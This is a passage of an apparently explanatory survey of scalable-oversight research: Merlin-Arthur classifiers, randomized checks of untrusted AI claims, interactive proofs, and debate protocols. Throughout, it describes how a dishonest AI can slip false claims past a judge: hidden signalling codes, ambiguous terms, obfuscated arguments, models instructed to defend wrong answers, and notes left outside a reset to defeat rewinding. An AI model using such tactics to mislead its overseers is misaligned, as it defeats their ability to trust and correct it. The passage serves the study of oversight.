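A judge who trains with one adviser may also learn to treat the adviser's choice of evidence as a code. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of images of boats and islands, with sea and sky equally common in both groups. The adviser can show a patch of sea whenever the image contains a boat and a patch of sky whenever it contains an island. The judge soon classifies every image correctly, although the patches themselves are not evidence of a boat or an island.

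A second, hostile selector is meant to stop the helpful selector and the judge from relying on a code. The judge, Arthur, receives one feature of an image at a time, either from Merlin, who tries to help him name the right class, or from Morgana, who tries to make him name the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know who sent it, and he may answer "Don't know!" If the code uses sky to mean "island", Morgana can break it by sending a patch of sky from an image of a boat. Arthur then has to stop relying on sea and sky, and Merlin has to find features that really distinguish boats from islands.

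The contest gives a lower bound on the *precision* of Merlin's features, which is the average probability that another image with the same feature belongs to the same class. Let *c* be how often Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's feature, and *s* how often Morgana gets him to name the wrong one, each measured on whichever class is worse. If the two classes are equally common,

precision ≥ 1 − *c* − *ks* / (1 − *c* + *ks*).

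Error rates of 5% guarantee a precision of at least 90% in the simplest case, where *k* is 1, but only 71% if *k* is 6.

*k* is larger when Morgana is worse than Merlin at finding the features that Merlin uses. It is also larger when there is what Wäldchen and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation, which they illustrate with two classes of seven images each. In the first class, six images contain a single fish each and the seventh contains six pieces of fruit. In the second, six images contain a single piece of fruit each and the seventh contains all six fish. Each particular fish appears once in each class, so seeing it doesn't help Arthur identify the class. But if Merlin and Arthur treat any fish as a sign of the first class and any fruit as a sign of the second, they succeed on six of the seven images in each class, and Morgana can fool Arthur only on the seventh.

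Nobody can yet confirm that a realistic dataset is free of this quirk, so the guarantee depends on an assumption. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the bound calculated with that assumption always stayed below the measured precision. It was close to the measured precision when the selectors showed many pixels and well below it when they showed few.

In another test, using census data, Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier to accept only men and penalized Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin still signaled it by showing education for men and weekly working hours for women. When Arthur also had to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to revealing the person's sex directly. Under a heavier penalty, Merlin hid it, but accuracy fell to 45%.

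Morgana is mainly useful for testing on cases with known answers. The town could measure how often a hostile AI uses genuine passages to get officials to accept false claims, and then decide how far to trust passages from any AI.

Debate in its 2018 form lacks this guarantee, because the judge sees both sides' features together. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which no single feature gives any information about the class, so none could be reused as evidence on its own. The judge can still always answer correctly by combining the two sides' features with a convention about which feature Merlin sends.

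### What a reply can reveal

The rules for replying can also make selected evidence more informative. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) describe two friends who disagree about which of two television channels is better. An expert has written a report for each weekday, and each report favors one channel. One friend quotes Tuesday's report in favor of channel A. The other could reply with Wednesday's or Thursday's, both of which favor channel B. The reports carry equal weight, but 69% of 58 students thought Wednesday's was the better reply. Someone who replies with Thursday's report seems to admit that Wednesday's favors channel A.

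Glazer and Rubinstein show that a listener can use this kind of inference deliberately. Suppose the listener wants the channel that most of the five reports favor but has time for only two reports. Under one of the best rules, if A's supporter opens with Monday's report, B's supporter can win only by replying with Tuesday's. If B's supporter replies with Wednesday's instead, the listener can infer that Tuesday's report favors A, since B's supporter would otherwise have used it. That makes two reports for A and one for B, with two unknown, so there is a 75% chance that A has the majority. A listener who just counted the two quoted reports would put that chance at 50%.

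With a full set of such rules, the listener reaches the wrong conclusion in 3 of the 32 possible combinations of reports. The best rules lead to 4 mistakes if only one friend may speak, and 5 if both must choose at the same time. Adding a critic who chooses without hearing the advocate can therefore lead to more mistakes than letting the advocate speak alone under well-designed rules.

The listener can avoid all mistakes if A's supporter may make claims about more reports than the listener sees. A's supporter claims that the report favors A on each of three named days, and B's supporter wins only by showing a report that proves one of those claims wrong. If a majority of the reports really do favor A, A's supporter can name three days truthfully, and B's supporter has no such report to show. Otherwise at least one of the three claims is false, and B's supporter knows which report to show.

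The same rule works for the ten items. The advocate lists six that it says favor the claim, and the critic may show the judge one of the six to prove that it doesn't favor the claim. If the critic can't, the judge accepts the claim. The judge reads at most one item and is right 73.3% of the time, as often as after reading all ten. When each side showed three items and neither could reply to the other, the judge read up to six and was right 57.7% of the time.

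A second AI can correct the picture only if it is competent and tries to expose the advocate, and if the judge can tell which side an item of evidence favors. The judge may be unable to tell with the bridge report, since the two AIs could agree on what the engineer wrote about cold weather and still disagree about whether it counts against letting trucks across. Some debate protocols split such a dispute into smaller claims until the judge can settle one.

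## What can a person establish by questioning a single untrusted AI?

Suppose the advocate in the last example lists six items as favoring the claim, but one of them doesn't. The critic knows which item to show the judge. Without a critic, a judge who checks one of the six at random has only a one-in-six chance of finding it.

The judge still has an advantage, because the AI must commit to an answer before it knows what the judge will check. For some claims, the judge can also use a check that is likely to expose an error wherever it is. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a well-known one in 1977. Suppose an AI claims that C is the product of A and B, all n × n matrices (square grids of numbers). Multiplying A by B the usual way takes about n³ steps. Instead, the judge tosses a coin n times to get a column *t* of zeros and ones, works out B*t* and then A(B*t*), and compares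 the result with C*t*. If C is right, the two always match. Each of the three products takes about n² steps, so for n = 1,000 the check takes about three million steps instead of a billion.

If C is wrong, at least half of all possible columns expose it. Suppose the number in row 2, column 3 of C is too large by 5. If the rest of the row is right, the second entry of C*t* is too large by 5 when the third coin came up 1, and correct when it came up 0. Other errors in the row could cancel this one, but not for both results of the third toss, because changing that toss alone changes the discrepancy by 5. Each check therefore catches a wrong C with probability at least 1/2, and the chance that twenty independent checks all miss it is less than one in a million.

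The AI must hand over C before the judge tosses the coins, because an AI that already knew *t* could falsify any column of C that *t* multiplies by zero, and the check would not catch it. Longer interactive proofs apply the same idea repeatedly. After each answer, the verifier makes new random choices and bases the next question on them.

### When has a claim passed enough checks?

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a procedure for a person with limited time. A question counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing the check, however the AI answers. The person may also ask for clarification and use the answers to decide what to look at next, but those answers don't count toward accepting the claim.

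Let *q* be the highest probability with which a false claim can pass a check that the person carries out correctly. For Freivalds' check, *q* is 1/2. People make mistakes, so let *c* be the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly. In the worst case, every mistake lets a false claim through, and a false claim then passes with probability

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The person keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by *q̄* after every passed check. They accept the claim when the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest chance of accepting a false claim they will tolerate. They reject it at the first failed check, or if they run out of rounds. With *δ* at 5%, the score has to reach 20. Each pass of a perfectly executed Freivalds check doubles the score, so five passes are enough.

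The soundness theorem is that for every false claim and every strategy the AI might use,

P(accept) ≤ *δ*.

The proof treats the score as a gambler's money. If the claim is false, each check multiplies the money by 1/*q̄* with probability at most *q̄*, and otherwise reduces it to zero. The money doesn't grow on average, so a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. This holds even if the AI adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

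For a true claim, let *a* be the lowest probability that an honest AI gives an adequate answer in a round, and let *K* be the number of rounds needed to reach the threshold. The completeness theorem is that

P(accept) ≥ *a*₁*c*₁ × *a*₂*c*₂ × … × *a*_K*c*_K.

A score of 20 doesn't mean the claim is 95% likely to be true. Suppose nine out of ten claims an AI makes are false. Of 100 claims, the procedure might accept 4 or 5 of the 90 false ones and all 10 true ones, so about 30% of the accepted claims would be false.

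### A schedule with one conflict

Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. The organizer first writes a complete list of requirements, such as that Lee's keynote and panel don't overlap. In each round, the organizer draws a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If Lee's sessions run from 10:00 to 10:30 and from 10:15 to 10:45, that check fails whatever the AI answers.

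Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them. A random check finds the conflict with probability 1/20, so 60 checks all miss it with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Now suppose the organizer makes a mistake on 2% of checks, and every mistake on a good entry looks like a conflict. A faultless schedule then passes all 60 checks with probability 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

Here the organizer would do better to check every requirement on the list once. This takes a third of the work, finds the conflict 98% of the time and passes a correct schedule 67% of the time. Random checks are useful when a false claim breaks many requirements. If a quarter of the requirements fail, 11 random checks are enough to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%, whether the list has 20 entries or 20,000.

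Zhang and colleagues work out a version with ten sessions and 100 requirements. An organizer who does each check correctly 90% of the time would need 332 passed checks to reach the 5% target. If only one question in five were random and the rest followed up whatever looked suspicious, the organizer would need 1,663 passed checks, since the follow-up questions have no guaranteed chance of finding anything. An organizer with time for only 20 rounds would reject every schedule, including faultless ones.

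Many of the wrongful rejections happen because the organizer rejects a schedule at the first failed check. With 20 requirements and a 2% slip rate, an organizer who looked again at each apparent conflict would pass a faultless schedule about 98% of the time and miss a real conflict about 5.2% of the time, hardly more often than before. But this assumes that the second look is independent of the first, and a confusing record could easily mislead the same person twice. The AI might also cause the confusion. As Zhang and colleagues point out, *c* has to hold even against an AI that gives accurate answers in a form that makes them hard to check, so a person's average success rate isn't good enough evidence for it.

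### Several small checks or one long review

The organizer could go through the whole list because each entry was easy to check. Other claims take a long review in which the person has to keep a lot in mind at once. For those claims, a series of small checks might be more reliable.

Zhang and colleagues compare direct multiplication with repeated Freivalds checks for 20 × 20 matrices. The person should accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. Multiplying the matrices correctly would reveal any error, but the calculation is long. The example assumes that the person gets it right 93.8% of the time, so they could accept a false claim up to 6.2% of the time. With five Freivalds checks, which take the same total effort, they would accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91.1% of the time. With four checks, they could accept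 a false claim more than 5% of the time, and with six, they could accept a true one less than 90% of the time.

Splitting the review leaves the person less effort to spend on each check, and a true claim must pass all of them. In this example, the person must do each small check correctly about 98.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the single long one. Splitting helps only if the small checks are easy enough to make up for these drawbacks. If the direct multiplication were half as mentally demanding as the example assumes, a person doing it would accept 96.6% of true claims and at most 3.4% of false ones, so there would be no reason to split it. Splitting may also offer no advantage to an expert, who can manage a longer review.

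All these reliability figures are assumptions. Nobody has measured how well people carry out such checks, but Zhang and colleagues propose a trial to find out.

### The same kind of questioning between AIs

So far, the evidence comes from AIs questioning each other. In *Trust but Verify*, one model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five small claims. A second model accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim that looks weakest. Zhang and colleagues sorted the results by whether the first answer was correct. They counted an answer as accepted only if the first model never changed it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from the harder Humanity's Last Exam.

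| Questions | Prover and verifier | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
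| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the harder questions, Haiku accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones. *Trust but Verify* attributes this to the verifier's lack of subject knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of 198. When Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, probably because those were concentrated on hard questions, while the deliberate ones covered the whole set.

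None of this tests the theorems, because Haiku chose its own challenges, drew nothing at random, kept no score, and could accept an answer without asking anything. The theorems also cover "whatever the prover does", while only two instructions to deceive were tried here.

### When a correct answer depends on human judgment

A person can settle every check of the schedule from written records, but no such records show whether a clause in a contract is fair. Theorists model this kind of task as a computation that occasionally asks a person a small question and uses the answer. They call the person a *human-judgment oracle*. The person's answers define what is correct, but each question takes the person effort. The verifier is now an efficient program that tries to confirm the result while asking as few questions as possible.

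Classical interactive proofs can't check a computation that relies on human judgment. The result IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince an efficient verifier of the outcome of any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time. The proof rewrites the steps of the computation as algebra and checks the algebra at random points. This requires a full description of every step, and nobody can write one for how a lawyer interprets a clause.

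Theorists therefore look for proofs that *relativize*, meaning that their guarantees hold for any oracle. Such a proof does not depend on a theory of how people make judgments. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute considers an interactive proof irrelevant to AI safety unless it relativizes.

But no protocol with a single prover can do this efficiently for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved this for an oracle that gives random answers, in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*. For any number of steps *t*, a verifier can't check some computations of that length without asking the oracle a number of questions proportional to *t*, about as many as running the computation would take. Several rounds of interaction don't help, and neither does limiting how many questions a dishonest prover can ask the oracle.

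To see why, suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and is correct only if every passage is, and a lawyer would reject exactly one. The AI says the lawyer would accept them all, so one of its 1,000 answers is false. If the answers are unrelated to each other, the other 999 contain no clue to the false one, and a verifier that asks the lawyer about 50 random passages finds it 5% of the time.

Human judgments aren't random. Someone who rejects one clause will probably reject another with the same wording. The theorem doesn't rule out a protocol that exploits such regularities, but it would depend on assumptions about the judge or the task.

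### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues found two kinds of assumption that are enough. The first is that the computation is *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same even if a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers change.

In the simplest of their protocols to describe, the AI works through the whole task and lists every question with the answer it says the person would give. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so it can't change the list later without being caught. It then proves, by a standard method that involves no human judgment, that the listed answers lead to the output it claims. The verifier picks 2/*ε* entries at random and asks the person those questions. If the output is false, more than a fraction *ε* of the answers must be wrong, so the chance that every pick misses them is less than 14%. Repeating the protocol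 lowers this chance further.

Suppose an AI reads 100,000 letters to a company and claims that most are complaints, when only 49% are. To show a majority, it must mislabel at least 1,001 letters, or 1%. A person who checks the AI's labels on about 300 random letters has a 95% chance of finding a false one. Without the labels, they would need to read around 6,800 random letters to tell 49% from 51% equally reliably. With the labels, about 300 would still be enough if there were a million letters.

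Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that changes with a single answer wouldn't mean much. They suggest making other tasks robust by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

That protects against people's occasional mistakes but much less against an AI that lies about the answers that matter. Suppose five lawyers judge each of the 1,000 passages, giving 5,000 answers. To hide the bad passage, the AI has to falsify only three of the five answers about it. A verifier would need about 5,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one of these, as many as it would take to ask all five lawyers about every passage. Robustness is plausible for claims about totals and averages, but much less so for a contract that one clause can ruin or a bridge report in which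 one sentence about cold weather settles the question. By checking 60 random passages, the verifier could establish that fewer than 5% of a contract's passages are bad, but the lawyer could do that without the AI's help.

In the model, the person also always gives the same answer to the same question. A real AI can't ask someone 100,000 questions, so it has to predict the answers. If it mispredicted the person's answers on 2% of letters, an honest AI would pass all 300 comparisons only 0.2% of the time. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but then a dishonest AI could tell a few lies without being caught, and the gap between true and false claims would have to be wider.

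### Oracles with algebraic structure

The second assumption, which is about the oracle instead of the computation, is that a low-degree polynomial describes all of the oracle's answers. The verifier then needs to ask only one question. Two different polynomials of degree 3, for example, agree on at most three inputs. So if an AI has committed to a low-degree polynomial that gives even one wrong answer, that polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere, and a random input will almost certainly reveal the error.

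This assumption doesn't suit human judgment. Suppose input 4 stands for "Is clause 4 fair?" and input 5 for the same question about clause 5. The verifier's random input might be 7,318,226,941, which doesn't stand for any clause, so a lawyer couldn't answer it. The assumption works better for a fixed database, which mathematicians can always extend to a polynomial. But each value of that polynomial at a random point combines every entry in the database, so someone trustworthy has to compute it. Chen and colleagues regard the result as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which might one day include some kinds of human judgment.

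Under either assumption, the verifier must already know the procedure that turns the small answers into a verdict, even if the verifier is too slow to carry it out. Chen and colleagues say that tasks people don't know how to do remain an open problem. The official has no list of small questions whose answers would determine a decision about the bridge.

### Resetting the AI between questions

The cryptographic fingerprint stops the AI from adjusting its answers to earlier questions, but only if the AI can't break the cryptography, which is risky to assume about very capable systems. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with rewinding, which is possible only when the prover is a program. The verifier saves a copy of the AI's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The AI then has no memory of the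 first question, so its answers can't depend on the verifier's other questions.

A verifier can reset an AI between questions, which is like questioning many copies of a witness in separate rooms. For robust computations, this gives a protocol that is sound even against an AI with unlimited computing power. The protocol fails if the AI can leave itself notes anywhere that the verifier doesn't reset, such as a file or a website.

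Guan and colleagues used handwritten digits to measure how much work the verifier has to do, with a network like the six-pixel judge from the 2018 pixel game as the oracle. The claim to verify was that the network would classify most of a set of random six-pixel views of an image as a particular digit. The verifier queried the network on only about 76 views, even as the total grew from 256 to about 67 million, and had less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false claim. It saved time only above about seven million views, because Guan and colleagues had computed the network's answers in advance and looking one up took almost no time. A person takes much longer to answer, so the verifier would save time with far fewer views.

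The experiment used only honest provers, so only the mathematics supports the soundness claim. Guan and colleagues also chose images for which the result was robust. Reversing it would typically have required changing about 30% of the network's answers. Nobody has yet shown how many realistic oversight tasks have results nearly as robust.

### People who check one step at a time

All of these protocols need small questions that a person can answer reliably. Ought (2020), a research organization, tested whether splitting an argument into steps produces such questions. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from smaller claims, each with supporting quotations, and a second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Participants saw each step without the rest of the argument and estimated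 how likely it was to hold. At least four participants judged each step, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed.

The experiment covered 49 claims, with 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two layers of argument and the most favorable scoring rule, the combined verdicts accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. However, Ought chose that rule after seeing the data, and it oddly passed a step if nearly everyone who judged it gave it at least a 23% chance. A more natural rule required about three quarters of the judges to give each step at least 50%. Under that rule, the verdicts accepted half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones, which is 59% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

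The participants disagreed widely about the same steps, so *c* is probably well below 98.9%. Requiring every step to pass also has the same weakness as rejecting a schedule at the first apparent conflict, because one pessimistic judgment can cause a true claim to be rejected.

Many of the steps were short but still hard to judge. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations used the phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could mean teenagers. The full review made it clear that the activists were older, partly because one had graduated from college, but no short quotation showed this. In eight of the nine false claims that Ought examined, judges did not notice that part of the claim had no supporting evidence.

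A better-designed experiment might have produced better results. Mistakes by the experts contributed to 8 of the 12 rejections of true claims, and Ought considers its instructions to the judges unclear. On the other hand, the film reviews were only one page long and required no specialist knowledge, and the experts chose claims they thought would suit the method.

The second expert could often see what was missing but couldn't say so, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals. Ought proposes letting the second expert make claims too, each backed by evidence and open to rebuttal.

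## What does a debate between two AIs make checkable in theory?

In a debate, a second AI takes the role of Ought's second expert and is free to say what is wrong with an argument. One AI, Alice, makes a claim, and the other, Bob, disputes it. Bob picks a step of Alice's argument that he thinks is wrong, Alice breaks it into smaller steps, and they repeat this until the judge can settle the remaining disagreement.

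### Finding one false step by halving

Suppose Alice says there are 19 primes among the numbers from 1 to 64, when there are really 18. The judge doesn't want to test 64 numbers, so Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 19, so at least one is false. Bob disputes a false one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
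|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 2 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 |

The dispute ends with Alice's claim that 51 is prime, which is false because 51 is 3 × 17. The judge has done six additions and tested one number. If Alice had started with the true total, she could have given true figures at every step, and Bob would have lost no matter which half he disputed.

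Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how much a short debate can settle. Each round halves the range of numbers in dispute, so about 1,000 rounds would cover all numbers of up to 300 digits, far too many to test one by one. The same method works for other long calculations. One AI, Alice, gives the result and the calculation's state at the halfway point, and the other, Bob, says which half contains an error. They then repeat this on that half, and after 40 rounds they have narrowed a trillion-step calculation to a single step.

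### From a game tree to PSPACE

Complexity theorists sort questions by the resources needed to answer them. They treat the judge of a debate as an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Each extra turn in the debate lets this judge settle harder questions.

| Who speaks | The answer is yes if | Class |
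|---|---|---|
| Nobody | the judge can work it out alone | P |
| Alice | Alice can give a proof that the judge can check | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | Alice can say something that survives every possible reply | Σ₂P |
| Both, for a fixed number of turns | Alice can win whatever Bob says | a level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Both, for a number of turns that grows polynomially with the question's length | Alice can win whatever Bob says | PSPACE |

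PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the answer takes exponentially long to compute. Examples include counting primes and deciding who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

The judge can evaluate the end of any path through the tree of all possible debates. An earlier position is a win for Alice if it is her turn and at least one option leads to a win for her, or if it is Bob's turn and all of his options do. Applying this rule backwards from the ends of the paths determines who wins from the start. Debate reaches this class because, by a textbook theorem, every PSPACE question can be rewritten as a question about who wins such a game. Two perfect players will therefore always lead the judge to the right answer. With 100 turns and two options at each, the tree has about 10³⁰ paths, and the judge evaluates one of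 them.

This kind of debate can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner by trying every path in turn, using only enough memory for one path at a time.

A debate, unlike the single-AI protocols behind IP = PSPACE, can end on a question for a person, such as whether a contract clause is fair. The debaters, Alice and Bob, only need to predict that person's answer.

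Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. The theorem assumes that both AIs play perfectly, however much computing that takes. In the example with primes, for instance, Bob had to know the true count for each half.

### Questioning copies of a debater

Halving also requires Alice to describe the halfway point precisely. If a full description is too long for the judge to read, Alice has to summarize it, and a vague summary lets her change her meaning later. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe this happening in human debates they ran at OpenAI in late 2019.

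The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, even smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour weren't reliable, because the dishonest debater could dodge questions and change the subject. The researchers then had the debaters argue in rounds, each about a single claim or objection from the previous round.

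The next problem was that debaters could exploit ambiguous terms. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills. If the term includes the air, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent challenged.

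The researchers responded with a stricter form of cross-examination. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which step later came under attack, so it can't pick the meaning that helps defend that step. If it says that the iceberg includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If it says that only the ice counts, the honest debater attacks the claim about spilling. If several copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers relied on players to return in good faith to an earlier point in the debate. They also proposed questioning a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point.

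In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions where a yes answer has a proof that may be exponentially long but is easy to check step by step. No judge could read a proof that long, but Alice's copies have to answer questions about it as if she had written it all down beforehand.

### How much does the judge have to read?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) applies cross-examination to a computation that Alice does write down. It defines a question's *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to decide it.

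A circuit represents the computation as a network of gates, each of which combines two bits according to a simple rule. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its two inputs and its output, and checks whether the output follows the gate's rule.

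If Alice's final answer is wrong, Bob can always find such a gate. He works through the circuit from the beginning until he reaches the first gate where her value is wrong. Its inputs are right, so the error must be in that gate. If all her values are right, he has nothing to point to. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge therefore reads at most

log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

With a million gates, that is 20 bits for the gate's number and 3 for the values.

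The method also shortens other debates. If the judge would need a long calculation to decide a debate, Alice can write it out and Bob can point to any error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that a judge can settle any PSPACE question by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The full result covers PSPACE/poly, which also allows a fixed table of advice for each question length.

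The judge can't do much better. A judge who reads 10 bits, choosing each one based on what they have read so far, could end up reading any of at most about 1,000 bits. If every bit of a million-bit question can affect the answer, the judge must be prepared to read at least 20 of them. Letting the judge make random choices would reduce that number by at most a few.

The number of queries guaranteed to be enough grows with the size of the circuit. The paper therefore overstates its result when it concludes that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity", since 20 is the minimum. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the bound is 43 bits. That is still very few, and a computer could look up the gate, leaving the judge with one small check.

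These figures don't measure how many minutes a person would need. A logic gate takes a moment to check, but if the disputed step is whether a clause in a contract is fair, a lawyer might need an hour to understand the question. The model doesn't include such questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list them as an open problem. Everyone must also agree on the circuit beforehand, and someone has to confirm that it computes what people want to know. In the model, the debaters again have unlimited computing power. The whole debate also depends on one answer, so a person who gets a tenth of such questions wrong will decide about a tenth of the debates wrongly. Errors could be more frequent if Bob or Alice can steer the debate toward questions that people predictably get wrong.

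### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Real AIs don't have unlimited computing power, and neither did the people who debated physics puzzles. In one debate, Beth Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that the water from one pipe would go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

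A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument, but only by weighing two whole arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

*Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, calls such cases *obfuscated arguments*. It illustrates the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, and nobody has published the factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks some number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he guesses that one range contains a factor, Alice splits that range in two, and he has to guess again. After a few dozen rounds, he will almost certainly be disputing a range that contains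 no factor, and the judge will side with Alice.

In the debate about primes up to 64, Bob won because he could count the primes in each half. Here he knows that Alice is wrong, but neither of them can find her error.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge for long, because the honest side could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But they also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks some statement A that is about 50% likely to be true. She then claims

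1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and Alice may not know which. She can defend each claim in the same way, with another statement. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

The researchers report that dishonest debaters could build arguments like this for every physics question they studied. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and language models may be better or worse than people at this. Still, the arguments came from ordinary physics, so the problem isn't limited to cryptography.

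A judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest arguments may also be long. Two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out already had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. The largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96%. If 30 independent steps each have a probability of 96%, the whole argument has a probability of only 29%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics. The honest expert may know from experience that an argument looks suspicious but be unable to explain why.

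Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is far below PSPACE and NEXP. MA contains the questions for which Alice can write a proof that a fast checker, which may toss coins, can verify with a small chance of error. They advise trusting an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because the conclusion could be false only if the argument had many flaws. Researchers have since developed both options.

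### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires that the honest debater be able to win with about as much work as it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. It also requires that the judge need only a few human judgments, however long the computation is.

In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of an argument that a patient person could check. Bob checks them all and points to an error, and a person looks only at that step. Obfuscation doesn't help Alice, because every step is on the page and Bob has time to check each one. Because Bob does the checking, the limit on single-AI protocols no longer applies, and the verifier needs only a constant number of human judgments.

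The paper also covers judgments on which people disagree. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search for studies, drop any with a clear methodological flaw, keep randomized trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine their results. Alice carries out the plan and records every decision. When she drops a study, she has to predict what share of people would agree that it has a clear flaw, say 75%. If Bob thinks her figure is wrong, he stops the debate and a group of people judge the study. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

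If Bob doesn't object, Alice still has to turn her 75% into a yes or a no before she continues. She and Bob each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine the answer, so neither of them can control it alone.

This version also assumes that the plan is *K*-Lipschitz for a small *K*, meaning that if no judgment's probability changes by more than *ε*, the probability that the plan ends in a yes changes by less than *Kε*. Without this assumption, slightly wrong predictions at thousands of steps could add up to a wrong conclusion. The number of human judgments needed grows with *K*² but not with the length of the plan.

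However, a constant number can still be very large. With the constants in the paper's protocol, even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because the judge has to detect differences of a fraction of a percentage point. A more careful analysis could surely reduce this number, but the theorem alone doesn't make the protocol practical.

The larger weakness is that Alice has to write everything out. An AI that produced a large program would have to explain how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An explanation of manageable length may not exist, especially if the AI relies on something like an expert's intuition. The debaters must also predict human judgments very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the human answers are sometimes wrong.

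### Letting Bob say he is unsure

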